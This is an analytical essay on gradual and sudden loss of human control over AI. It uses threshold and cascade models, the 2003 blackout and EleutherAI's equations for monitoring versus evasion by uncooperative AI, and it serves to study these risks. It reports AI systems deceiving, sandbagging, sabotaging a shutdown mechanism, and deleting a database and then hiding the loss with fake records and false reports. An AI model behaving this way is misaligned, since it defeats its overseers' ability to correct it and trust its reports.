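Some systems can settle into either of two states under the same conditions. Suppose a tax office uses AI to assess returns. If its inspectors check most of the assessments, they stay skilled at finding errors, and the errors they find easily justify the time. Inspectors who check hardly any lose that skill, find few errors and see no reason to check more. Two offices with the same workload could therefore check very different shares of their assessments, and each would tend to continue as it was.

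Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), explain abrupt shifts in ecosystems and the climate with a standard model of such systems, the fold catastrophe. Its simplest form is

d*x*/d*t* = *a* + *x* − *x*³

Here *x* is the state of the office, which is low when the inspectors check most assessments and high when they check very few. The pressure to delegate is *a*, which might rise with the workload. The left-hand side is the speed at which *x* changes, so the office settles where that speed is zero. The term *x* is reinforcing feedback, because it pushes the office further from zero in whichever direction it has already moved. The term −*x*³ is balancing feedback, which is weak near zero but eventually outgrows the reinforcing term and keeps *x* within limits. The numbers have no units, and nobody has fitted the equation to a real tax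 office.

When *a* is 0, the office can rest at −1, 0 or 1. It returns to −1 or 1 after a small disturbance. The state at 0 is only a boundary, and an office slightly above it drifts up to 1. As the pressure rises, the lower state and the boundary move towards each other:

| Pressure *a* | Lower stable state | Boundary | Shock needed to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
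| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 0.11 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |

They meet where the slope of *x* − *x*³, which is 1 − 3*x*², equals zero. That gives *x* = −1/√3 ≈ −0.58 and *a* = *x*³ − *x* ≈ 0.385. When *a* rises above this value, the lower state no longer exists, and the office moves to *x* ≈ 1.15.

Someone who watched only how much the inspectors check would see a mild decline before the jump. When the pressure *a* reaches 0.3, *x* has moved by only 0.21, but the shock needed to tip the office has fallen by more than half. Suppose flu empties the office for a month and pushes *x* up by 0.5. At a pressure of 0.2, the inspectors come back and the office recovers. At 0.3, the same flu tips it into the upper state. The same kind of event can therefore be harmless for years and later trigger the jump. Scheffer and colleagues expect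 disturbances to set off many transitions well before conditions reach the threshold.

The office can still recover for a while after the pressure crosses the threshold. If *a* settles at 0.4, *x* takes about 19 units of time to go from −1 to 1 and spends most of that time near −0.58. By comparison, at *a* = 0 the office undoes 86% of a small disturbance in one unit. If someone lowers the pressure to 0.3 while *x* is still below −0.34, the office returns to the lower state.

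### Why going back is harder

Once the office has tipped, undoing the last small increase in pressure does not tip it back. If *a* returns to 0.38, *x* stays at about 1.15, and if *a* returns to 0, where it started, *x* falls only to 1. The upper state disappears when *a* falls to about −0.385, and *x* then drops to about −1.15. To reverse the change, someone has to lower the pressure by 0.77, twice the rise that caused it. This dependence on the path already taken is called hysteresis.

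The factor of two comes from the symmetry of this equation and could be larger or smaller in real systems. Scheffer and colleagues describe dry regions where bare land may need more rain to recover its plants than the last patches of vegetation needed to survive. For the tax office, the equivalent of the extra rain is a workload light enough for new inspectors to learn on cases that the AI could assess more cheaply.

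Another way back is to push *x* itself below the boundary, for instance with a law that makes inspectors check every return for two years. The push has to be larger than 1 at *a* = 0 and about 1.7 at *a* = 0.38, so the law would work best if the pressure were also eased.

### Cascades

Slow change can also end suddenly because systems depend on one another. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) begins with power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need the stations for electricity. In the paper's model, each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa. Destroying a random share of A's nodes makes their partners in B fail. This cuts some of B's surviving nodes off from its main connected cluster, and those nodes stop working too. Their partners in A then fail, which breaks up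 A further. The failures go back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

The result depends on the average number of links per node within each network. With four links per node, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues give these figures for random networks:

| Nodes destroyed at the start | Nodes still working, one network alone | Nodes still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
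| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

A single network shrinks smoothly and keeps a working core until 75% of its nodes are gone. The dependent pair does only a little worse at first, then collapses completely when between 38% and 39% of its nodes are gone. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, describes the same contrast between isolated and dependent networks.

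Slow change can make collapse easier to trigger. If operators save money by cutting redundant links until each node has three on average, destroying 18% of the nodes is enough to cause it. At about 2.46 links, the pair of networks collapses without any initial damage. A few highly connected nodes protect a single network against random failures, but they make a dependent pair more fragile because a highly connected node in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other.

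Whether the collapse is abrupt depends on how tightly the two networks are coupled and how each is laid out. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, showed that weakening the coupling between two random networks enough turns the abrupt collapse into a continuous decline. But *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports that for two coupled lattices, in which each node links only to its neighbours, any coupling at all makes the collapse abrupt. Power grids and roads also link mostly neighbouring places, so a small amount of dependence might be more dangerous for them than the results for random networks suggest.

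Kasirzadeh cites this work as showing how local failures can overload other parts of a network. In the model, however, nodes fail because they lose their partner or their connection to the main cluster, not because they are overloaded. That may suit her argument better, since a hospital whose AI supplier goes offline has lost something it depends on. To apply the model to AI, researchers would need to know which organisations stop working without which others, and how many have a fallback.

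### Growth that people notice late

Exponential growth can take people by surprise even without a threshold. Suppose AI agents at a bank copy a faulty piece of code from one another, and the number of programs containing it doubles every month. The bank has 100,000 programs, and its auditors notice the fault once it is in about 1,000 of them. Starting from one program, the fault takes ten months to reach that point and less than seven more to reach every program. If a repair takes eight months, the auditors are too late, even though the growth rate never changed. Noticing the fault at 100 programs would give them only about three more months.

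The change is a surprise here because people's attention and speed are limited. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to a car that travels some distance before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes may not prevent a crash. The surprise also requires the growth to keep its pace until it is large, and a lot of growth doesn't. The cheating among Vaid's networked agents, for example, stopped when they moved on to a second problem. The bank's case has no hysteresis, because the problem ends once the programmers remove the fault, though the misdirected money may be lost.

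### The blackout of August 2003

The best-documented examples of sudden failures that build up slowly come from engineering. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Ontario with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The day was hot but not exceptionally so, and demand on FirstEnergy's Ohio network, where the trouble began, was below its record.

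Investigators found weaknesses that had existed long before that afternoon. FirstEnergy had not properly studied what would happen around Cleveland and Akron if several lines or power stations failed together. It had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines. Its software for working out which further failure would be dangerous had been troublesome since 1995, so staff ran it by hand, and they didn't consult it that day. Its alarm system could not alert anyone to its own failure. The industry body responsible for reliability knew that some of its standards were vague, and it had no power to enforce them.

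The alarms stopped working shortly after 14:14, and nobody in the control room realised for more than an hour. The regional coordinator might have warned them, but its analysis tool was down for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst who had fixed one fault went to lunch without switching the automatic mode back on.

Just before 15:05, the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then a FirstEnergy line touched a tree and disconnected. Two more lines did the same at 15:32 and 15:41. Each loss shifted power onto the remaining lines, some of which carried over 150% of their normal limit before they failed too. Until another major line disconnected at 16:05:57, FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off some of its customers. After that, no human could have stopped it. Protective relays, which cannot distinguish a severe overload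 from a short circuit, disconnected line after line across the region. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

"The trigger" could mean the first tree contact, which used up the safety margin, or the line failure at 16:05:57, which started the rapid cascade. Neither would have mattered much in a well-prepared network.

The collapse took about seven minutes, but some Americans waited two days for electricity, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Reconnecting the last line would not have restarted the 508 generating units that had shut down. This resembles hysteresis in one respect, because undoing the last step was far from enough. But nothing kept the grid dark in the way that a lack of skills might keep a tax office in its upper state. Everybody wanted the power back, engineers knew how to restore it, and most of the eastern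 grid was still running.

The extent of the blackout also fits the work on coupling. Québec kept nearly all its power. It connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily. However, such links cannot provide immediate support when a generator fails.

The case is mixed evidence for a gradual loss of control. The trees were growing, but most of the other weaknesses had simply been there for years, and the alarm failure and the forgotten switch were bad luck that day. The case shows that old weaknesses can stay harmless for a long time and then combine within an hour. It is weaker evidence that such weaknesses steadily build up or drive one another.

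The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 also built up slowly before it happened suddenly, but it ended much better. *Crash Cart*, a statement by Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the US futures regulator, describes markets that were nervous all day about economic news from Europe, with sellers struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. The crash started when one firm's algorithm began selling 75,000 contracts, worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so the frantic trading it helped to cause made it sell faster. An automatic pause in trading stopped this feedback. FirstEnergy had no comparable automatic system for cutting off customers to relieve its overloaded lines.

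### Do institutions have thresholds?

Many complex systems change smoothly, and the tax office might be one of them. If we replace + *x* in the equation with − *x*, the reinforcing feedback and the jump both disappear. As *a* rises from 0 to 0.385, *x* climbs steadily from 0 to about 0.34, and it falls again when *a* falls. Using the original equation means assuming that feedback is strong enough to create two states. Scheffer and colleagues mention that inappropriate use of the fold model has caused controversy. They also describe systems that are very sensitive within some range but have no second state to get stuck in. In at least one mathematical model of AI oversight, the oversight usually fails smoothly.

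The premise is only that slow change *can* end abruptly, and people can look for the conditions that make this possible. One is self-reinforcing feedback, as when an organisation checks AI's work less because it has lost the skill to check, and loses more of that skill by checking less. Another is tight coupling, as when an organisation cannot work for a day without its supplier.

This reply is more convincing for single institutions than for a whole society. Suppose 1,000 tax offices each have their own threshold, and the pressures on them rise at different speeds. If 50 offices tip each year, each one changes abruptly, but the national figures decline steadily over twenty years. Each office would still be hard to restore. A sudden national change would need something to make many offices tip at about the same time, such as a shared supplier, a common budget cut or a habit of copying one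 another.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody has measured a threshold for human control over AI. Kasirzadeh compares crossing one to a glass shattering under increasing pressure, but her paper doesn't try to estimate the value of any critical threshold. Scheffer and colleagues point out that researchers can locate thresholds in systems that tip repeatedly, such as lakes, but are much less likely to do so in a system that exists only once, such as the climate. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Researchers studying human control over AI have no second civilisation to use as a comparison. Ecologists can track changes in a lake by counting fish, but researchers haven't agreed on what to measure to track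 human control over AI.

A threshold may exist even if no one has measured it. At 15:06, FirstEnergy didn't know that it was one failure from trouble, and investigators only worked this out afterwards with simulations. Statistical warning signs might one day help, although *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that common ones can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. For now, any claim that society is close to such a threshold, or far from it, is a guess. Researchers could make better estimates for hospitals, banks and tax offices, because there are many of them and some fail. For instance, they could find out how few trained staff an office can have before it stops recovering from an ordinary software failure.

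### A jump in what AI can do

People could also lose control abruptly, without a long decline. A hurricane can black out a well-run grid, and Scheffer and colleagues list a large, sudden external force among the causes of big shifts, even in a system that responds smoothly. Grey and Segerie describe how AI systems that improve themselves could gain capabilities faster than people learn to understand or control them. In Kasirzadeh's decisive pathway, a superintelligent system uses the computing power it acquires to acquire more. AI Impacts says that fast change leaves people less time to notice problems and choose a response, but it also lists several counterarguments, including that AI will probably speed up risk detection and response too.

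A sudden loss of control could therefore happen without accumulation, but accumulation reduces the size of the shock needed to cause one. In the threshold model, an office under no pressure tips only after a shock larger than 1, while an office at a pressure of 0.3 tips after a shock of 0.45. Similarly, a society that has lost its skilled reviewers and its fallbacks might lose control after a fairly modest advance in AI that a better-prepared society would have withstood. Keeping inspectors in practice would protect the office against shocks between 0.45 and 1, but not against larger ones. The more likely a very large jump in capability is, the weaker the case for relying only on repairs to the slow factors.

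## A mathematical model of oversight and misbehaviour

Describing feedback in words doesn't establish how strong it is. In 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a mathematical model of one important case, the contest between monitoring AI and evading that monitoring. David Johnston, its main author, knows of no earlier attempt to quantify this contest. He asks whether the AI that builds the next generation of AI will mostly cooperate with human oversight or mostly undermine it, not whether the future will be good overall.

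### Two pools of labour

Johnston divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if a mature audit, done later with better tools, would flag it as something the developers did not want, and it also tends to produce successors that behave the same way. Cooperative work tends to produce cooperative successors. He classifies individual tasks rather than whole systems, so 95% of a single AI system's work can fall in one category and 5% in the other.

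Uncooperative labour grows in two ways. The first is leakage, in which people or cooperative AI produce it by accident. For instance, a well-behaved AI system might write a training exercise that happens to reward its successor for hiding failed tests. The second is self-propagation, in which uncooperative AI produces more of it, as when a system that already hides failed tests writes training data from which its successor learns to do the same. There is no leakage in the other direction, because carelessness rarely makes a system more cooperative.

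People and cooperative AI also build up monitoring, which here includes audits, filters and corrected training data, while uncooperative AI builds up ways to evade it. Some evasion happens without anyone trying, because larger and stranger systems can fail in ways that existing monitors don't cover.

### The equations

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| *q_u*, *q_c* | Uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI labour | 5% and 95% |
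| *q_h* | Human labour, as a multiple of AI labour | 5 |
| *k_cu*, *k_hu* | Leakage per unit of cooperative AI labour and of human labour | 0.062 each |
| *k_uu* | Self-propagation of uncooperative labour, relative to cooperative labour | 1 |
| *m* | Monitoring: misbehaviour that developers have documented, whether or not they have fixed it | equal to *e* |
| *e* | Evasion: misbehaviour that monitoring doesn't cover | equal to *m* |
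| *O* | Observed share of misbehaviour | 50% |
| *O_fix* | Share of misbehaviour that developers have observed and fixed | 28% |
| *ρ* | Rate at which developers fix documented misbehaviour | 1.27 |
| *δ* | Fraction of intercepted work that is lost, not turned to cooperative use | 0.7 |
| *γ* | Speed at which new AI labour replaces old | 1.75 |
| *a* | Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 |

The model measures time, *σ*, as the natural logarithm of the growth in AI labour, so one unit passes each time that labour grows by a factor of about 2.72. Fast and slow AI development therefore follow the same curve and differ only in how many months they take. If AI labour doubles every five months, as Johnston assumes, one unit lasts about seven months.

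The observed share is

*O* = *m*/(*m* + *e*)

Uncooperative labour's share of the pool changes at the rate

*q_u*′ = *γ*(*F_u*/*F* − *q_u*)

Here *F* is all new production of AI labour, and *F_u* is the uncooperative part of it. If 8% of new labour is uncooperative but only 5% of existing labour is, the share rises towards 8%. The uncooperative part is

*F_u* = (1 − *O_fix*)(*L* + *k_uu* *q_u*), where *L* = *k_cu* *q_c* + *k_hu* *q_h*

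The second bracket adds leakage, *L*, to self-propagation. The first removes whatever developers already know how to fix. Total production is what all three kinds of labour produce, less the work that fixes destroy:

*F* = *q_c* + *q_h* + *k_uu* *q_u* − *δ* *O_fix*(*L* + *k_uu* *q_u*)

The two remaining equations govern monitoring and evasion. If AI and people are equally good at monitoring, which is the central assumption, then

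*m*′ = *c_m*(*q_c* + *q_h*)/*F* − *m*

*e*′ = *c_0* + *a* *c_m* *q_u*/*F* − *e*

The constant *c_m* is the rate at which labour produces monitoring, and *c_0* is the rate at which growth in automation brings new failures that nobody has covered. Both are close to 1. The reinforcing feedback passes through *q_u* in the last equation. More uncooperative labour leads to more evasion, so developers observe and fix a smaller share of misbehaviour, and more of the next generation joins the uncooperative pool.

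The starting values come from thin evidence. OpenAI's monitors detected deception at rates between 4.8% and 1.6% for successive models in ordinary use. Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, though far less when the tasks were more realistic. Johnston put observed misbehaviour at 2.5%, guessed that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, and so estimated the total at 5%. He could not measure leakage, so he assumed that leakage and fixes are currently in balance and calculated the value that would hold the uncooperative share at roughly 5%.

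### One step, with and without people

At the start, leakage is 0.062 × (0.95 + 5) ≈ 0.369, and self-propagation adds 1 × 0.05, for a total of 0.419. Fixes remove 28% of this, which leaves *F_u* ≈ 0.302. Total production is 6 − 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.419 ≈ 5.918. New labour is therefore about 5.1% uncooperative, and

*q_u*′ ≈ 1.75 × (0.051 − 0.05) ≈ 0.0017

After seven months, the share would have risen from 5% to about 5.2%. Johnston chose the leakage rate to produce this small rise, so it is not evidence of safety.

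Now suppose AI labour has grown so much that human labour is negligible, while everything else is the same. Leakage is only 0.059, because there is less labour to leak, but self-propagation is still 0.05. New labour is 8% uncooperative, and the share rises by about 5 percentage points per unit of *σ*, thirty times as fast as before. This happens because human labour no longer dilutes the self-propagation, even though people are no more careless and AI systems no more cunning.

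This is why Johnston expects observed misbehaviour to start rising as AI takes over more of the work, if nobody does more to stop it. He expects that researchers should then also find misbehaviour passing from one AI system to another. If the rate rose without such transmission, the model's explanation would be wrong.

### The central run

With the central values, AI labour equals human labour after about a year, and nothing in particular happens at that point. The uncooperative share passes 10%, which Johnston treats as the start of high risk, about 1.4 years later, when AI labour is ten times human labour. If growth continues at the same pace, the share doesn't pass 20% until more than five years after AI labour equals human labour, and it settles near 25%. At that level, developers would observe about 34% of the misbehaviour, down from 50%, so they would see it in 8–9% of the work when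 the true figure was 25%.

The 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as Johnston says. Exceeding it also isn't in itself a loss of control, since people might still be able to prevent the outcomes they want to avoid when a tenth of AI labour works against them.

Johnston also ran the model repeatedly with seven of the parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. In 35% of the runs, the uncooperative share ended below 10%. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the median run crossed 20% about 1.4 years after AI labour equalled human labour. The fastest tenth had crossed by roughly the time the two were equal and the fastest quarter within about five months, while the slowest quarter took more than three years. The 35% depends on ranges that he had to choose, often without data, so it is not a forecast of the world's chance of being safe.

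In most failing runs, each generation of AI labour is slightly less cooperative than the last, and there is no single event at which people hand control to AI. The processes that decide the outcome operate before and after any date that might look like a handover. Johnston concludes that developers should aim for more than reaching a handover in good shape, because they would have to keep managing the same problem afterwards.

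That result supports the "gradually" part of the argument better than the "suddenly" part. But it is smooth partly because Johnston holds the parameters constant during each run, and the failure is abrupt if leakage jumps.

### Small changes and different endings

Changing one parameter at a time gives these long-run results:

| Change to the central values | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
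| None | About 25% |
| Self-propagation 3–4% higher | Full takeover |
| Self-propagation about 30% lower | Just under 10% |
| Leakage from AI half as high | Just under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Under 10% |
| Known misbehaviour fixed six times as fast | Under 10% |
| Known misbehaviour fixed almost instantly | About 8% |
| A different starting share | Still about 25% |

Faster fixing soon stops helping much, because developers can only fix what they have observed. The starting share makes no difference in the long run, because the pool moves towards the same balance wherever it begins. A developer that starts its automated research with an unusually clean set of AI systems would gain time but still reach that balance, unless it also changed one of the rates.

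The takeover in the second row has the same cause as the tipping of the tax office, where a stable state and a boundary moved together and disappeared. Once human labour no longer counts, the equations give:

| Self-propagation *k_uu* | Share at which the pool settles | Boundary beyond which it runs to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25% | 93% |
| 1.02 | 30% | 73% |
| 1.035 | 39% | 54% |
| 1.04 | none | none |

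When *k_uu* is 1.00, the world would need an enormous shock to cross the boundary. At 1.035, a jump of 15 percentage points would be enough, and by 1.04 the pool grows to 100% without any shock. A very small difference in *k_uu* can therefore lead to a completely different final outcome.

The comparison makes the divide look sharper than it would be in practice. With *k_uu* at 1.04, the pool almost stops changing between 30% and 50%, and it takes roughly 100 units of *σ* to cross that range. AI labour would have to grow by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰ for that to happen, which is impossible. Five years after AI labour equals human labour, the runs with 1.00 and 1.04 are only a few percentage points apart. A 4% error in *k_uu* therefore matters less than the table of endings suggests. A large error matters a great deal, because Johnston's own range is 0.85 to 1.35 and a takeover would be fast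 near the top of it.

### The comparison with AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a more dramatic change. A fictional company's AI system, Agent-3, supervises the training of its successor, Agent-4. Agent-3 is unreliable but not working against the company, whereas Agent-4 is working against it and plans to make the next system loyal to itself. This change happens within four to six months, while effective AI labour grows about sevenfold.

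In both EleutherAI's model and the scenario, oversight gets worse as AI labour grows, uncooperative systems try to pass on their aims, and people can see part of what is happening. The two differ mainly in leakage, the share of effort to build cooperative AI that produces uncooperative AI instead. To reproduce Agent-4, Johnston had to raise leakage suddenly to 0.9. The uncooperative share then rises from about 25% to nearly 100% while AI labour grows from ten to a hundred times human labour.

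A jump like this is hard to hide, even from poor monitors. If they catch a tenth of all misbehaviour, and misbehaviour rises from 5% to 50% of the work, detected misbehaviour rises from 0.5% to 5% of the work. New uncooperative labour must operate for a while before it builds up enough evasion to lower that figure. AI 2027 also includes such a signal, as tests raise red flags when Agent-4 thinks about deceiving the company.

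In the scenario's good ending, the company returns to a design whose reasoning people can follow, puts far more effort into safety and slows its progress. Johnston calculated that with leakage at 0.9, developers would have to become 30 times as productive at both monitoring and fixing to hold the uncooperative share at just over 10%. He estimated from the scenario that the company slows down by a factor of ten and spends ten times as much on safety. If the benefit of spending grows only with its square root, this multiplies safety work per unit of AI progress by 10 × √10 ≈ 32. He was surprised by how well the numbers agreed, but admits that a leakage of 0.8 or 0.99 would have given a very different answer, and that nothing in the scenario's text supports any of these values over the others.

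The model cannot easily represent the alignment breakthrough that rescues the fictional company. Johnston thinks leakage changes too little in his model and too much in AI 2027.

The scenario's timing has held up better than many readers expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, five months ahead of the scenario. These comparisons do not test whether misalignment arrives in a jump.

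A speedup factor of 1.7 does affect EleutherAI's starting point. Johnston assumed that AI speeds up its own development by about 20%, which makes AI labour a fifth of human labour. With a factor of 1.7, AI labour would be seven-tenths of human labour and would equal it within about three months instead of a year. But with relatively less human labour to dilute self-propagation today, a steady 5% share also implies less leakage, roughly 0.05. With that value, the equations give a long-run share of 17–18%, which is lower than before but still well above the threshold.

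The factor of 1.7 is uncertain. It rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the assessment. Lifland and colleagues report that METR put Anthropic's total acceleration at about 2 and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

### Rates that may not stay fixed

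Johnston lists constant leakage and constant self-propagation among the model's limitations. Leakage might rise as AI systems take on broader goals. A system that has to increase its company's market share has many more reasons to break rules than one that has to do well on benchmarks. Johnston kept the leakage rate constant partly because the audits behind his estimate already included such conflicts between goals and rules.

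Self-propagation could rise even if no system became more capable. Suppose half of the uncooperative pool passes on its tendencies well and the other half badly. The first half will then make up more of the next generation, which raises the average *k_uu*. Opportunities to spread also come and go, for instance when a system finds a new way to influence training data and developers take months to block it. Johnston let both rates fluctuate by 20% and found that the fraction of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to about 29%, or to 25% if occasional fluctuations were very large. The fraction fell because a bad period can have permanent effects, while good periods add little safety.

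In a different kind of model, the fixes themselves may change the rates. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats AI systems as a population under natural selection, in which people reduce the spread of any system they judge to be serving itself. Systems can continue to serve themselves, comply, use resources to look compliant, or use resources to spread where people cannot reach them.

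In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, complying reduces a system's growth by 10%, looking compliant reduces it by 15%, escaping reduces it by 20%, and people misjudge a tenth of systems. A penalty that removes 10% of growth is too weak to stop self-serving systems from spreading fastest. With a 30% penalty, compliant systems spread fastest. With a 90% penalty, systems that only look compliant do, because they keep 85% of their growth, while compliant systems, which people sometimes punish by mistake, keep 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 82%. Compliant systems spread fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

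EleutherAI's model cannot produce this result because it assumes that fixes never hit cooperative labour by mistake and that stronger suppression doesn't change how uncooperative labour behaves. Its estimate that fixing problems six times as fast would be enough may therefore be too optimistic. Lo and Zhao also use illustrative numbers and describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

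EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a short introduction to the model, argues that deception mostly distorts what people observe and can do much less to change the underlying rates of leakage and propagation. This is plausible for leakage, which is accidental, but less convincing for self-propagation, because a deceptive system that passes an audit has more chances to shape its successors than one that fails.

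*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) provides a little evidence on evasion. It compared 13 leading language models and found that models that recognised monitoring did not necessarily act against it. Average scores were only 0.18 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and 0.21 for sabotage, which gives some reason to think that evasion is weaker today than models' awareness would permit. But these averages cover everything a model does, so they cannot measure Johnston's *a*, which compares how much uncooperative labour gains by evading with how much cooperative labour gains by monitoring. He set *a* to 2 because a system has more to lose from being caught once than a monitor has from missing it once, but he has no strong reason to rule out 10.

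### Responses and self-propagation

The model holds policy fixed. In the central run, observed misbehaviour more than triples, yet developers keep devoting the same fraction of their effort to safety and governments do nothing. Jedlička's complaint about missing balancing feedback applies here too. The model does include some, because developers fix what they observe, but they don't increase their effort when observed misbehaviour rises. A response could keep the share below 10% or come too late to do so, and we can't tell which from the equations.

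They are also least reliable at high shares, because Johnston designed them for a world with much more cooperative than uncooperative labour. If a quarter of AI labour were uncooperative, it might attack the cooperative pool or capture part of it instead of just hiding. The cooperative pool might also run out of capacity to suppress it. On the other hand, developers who saw so much misbehaviour might move resources from building AI to controlling it. The model is therefore least informative about the 25% share in the central run and about the takeovers. Its more dependable result is that the share would rise above 10% if the central values were right.

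The most consequential assumption is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself, though most of it doesn't today. A chatbot that lies to a customer doesn't influence how anyone trains the next chatbot, and in 2025 AISI found that leading models could not yet copy themselves autonomously in the wild. Even the cheating that spread among Vaid's agents stopped when they moved on to another problem. Johnston expects self-propagation to become more common as AI does more of the work of building AI, but he already treats all of today's 5% as self-propagating. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated itself, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%, and the central run would be safe.

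Johnston puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions, mainly because they are very sensitive to leakage and self-propagation, and he is least satisfied with how he modelled those. He at least has present-day data on leakage, but the data on self-propagation indicate that there is almost none now, and he has no clear evidence of how much there will be.

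## Whether warnings would be recognised and acted on

In EleutherAI's central run, observed misbehaviour more than triples while developers and governments carry on as before. Real people would probably react at some point. The fourth premise is that they may react too late, because they don't recognise the warnings or can't agree on a response in time.

### Seven indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology takes its warning method from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops or building up equipment, and then looked for signs of it. An item on such a list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. The institute proposes seven indicators for loss of control:

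- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply.
- **Manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs, by misleading them or leaving out what matters.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** getting access, permissions or human help that the operator did not allow.
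- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing good behaviour over repeated updates and use.

In one example of goal misgeneralisation, researchers trained an agent on video game levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they put the coin in the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right. The institute cites an experiment by Palisade Research as an example of self-preserving behaviour. In that experiment, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer, but some models still sabotaged the mechanism.

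All seven indicators describe what an AI system does, so they cover passive loss of control poorly. The hypothetical ministry that went from 2,000 caseworkers to 100 might have seen none of them in ten years. The institute recognises the passive form, which it calls losing control *to* a system as opposed to losing control *of* it, and compares it to Soviet citizens gradually giving up property and free speech to the party. But it offers no indicator for how much control people have handed over.

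*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests some useful metrics, such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular films and articles that people create. It also acknowledges that researchers often have no outside reference point for judging how well an institution serves people. A rise in AI's share of corporate decisions from 20% to 40% would be easy to report, but nobody knows what level would be dangerous.

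### Six levels of severity

The institute sorts indications into what it calls five warning levels. There are actually six, because the numbering starts at 0.

| Level | Label | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research and controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
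| 3 | High | Similar incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Control has broken down, corrections fail, and harm is on a large scale |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most because people can still reverse the situation at Level 3 but perhaps not at Level 4, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's Q&A.

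However, the signs in the table do not measure reversibility. For example, the coding assistant that deleted a production database also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored. The institute connects this behaviour with deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case therefore combines three indicators with concealment and measurable harm, and meets every Level 4 sign except that such incidents be widespread. Yet the institute calls it isolated and quickly contained.

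The wording leaves open whether Level 4 requires all of these signs or only some. If some are enough, the world reached Level 4 in 2025 because of a reversible accident. If all are required, a single irreversible disaster might not qualify. A committee using the scale would have to settle this beforehand, because during a crisis each side would choose the reading that suited it.

The institute takes no position on the current level, but its evidence rules out Levels 0 and 1, since the database incident happened in real use. The test incidents of summer 2026 are harder to place. They suggest Level 3 because models from more than one company reached real organisations' systems, but the scale mostly counts incidents in ordinary use rather than in tests.

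The scale also doesn't adjust for how much a model is used. If a model misbehaves once in a million tasks and its use grows from 10 million tasks a month to 1 billion, incidents rise from 10 a month to 1,000 although the model is no worse. The harm would grow a hundredfold too, so the alarm would be justified. But the rising count could lead officials to demand better training when the cause was people relying on the model more.

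People can fail to recognise even a clear warning. The institute's Mariami Tkeshelashvili says people often dismiss such behaviour in deployed systems as "glitches". The institute also ran two simulations of an AI crisis and concluded from them that policymakers know little about what losing control could involve. A coloured scale may help, since ministers can understand a rating of "orange" without reading an audit.

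### Why the count misleads

An audit's result depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how much of the misbehaviour the audit catches. The observed rate is the product of the two, so very different situations can produce similar results:

| Situation | True rate | Share caught | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's estimate for today | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
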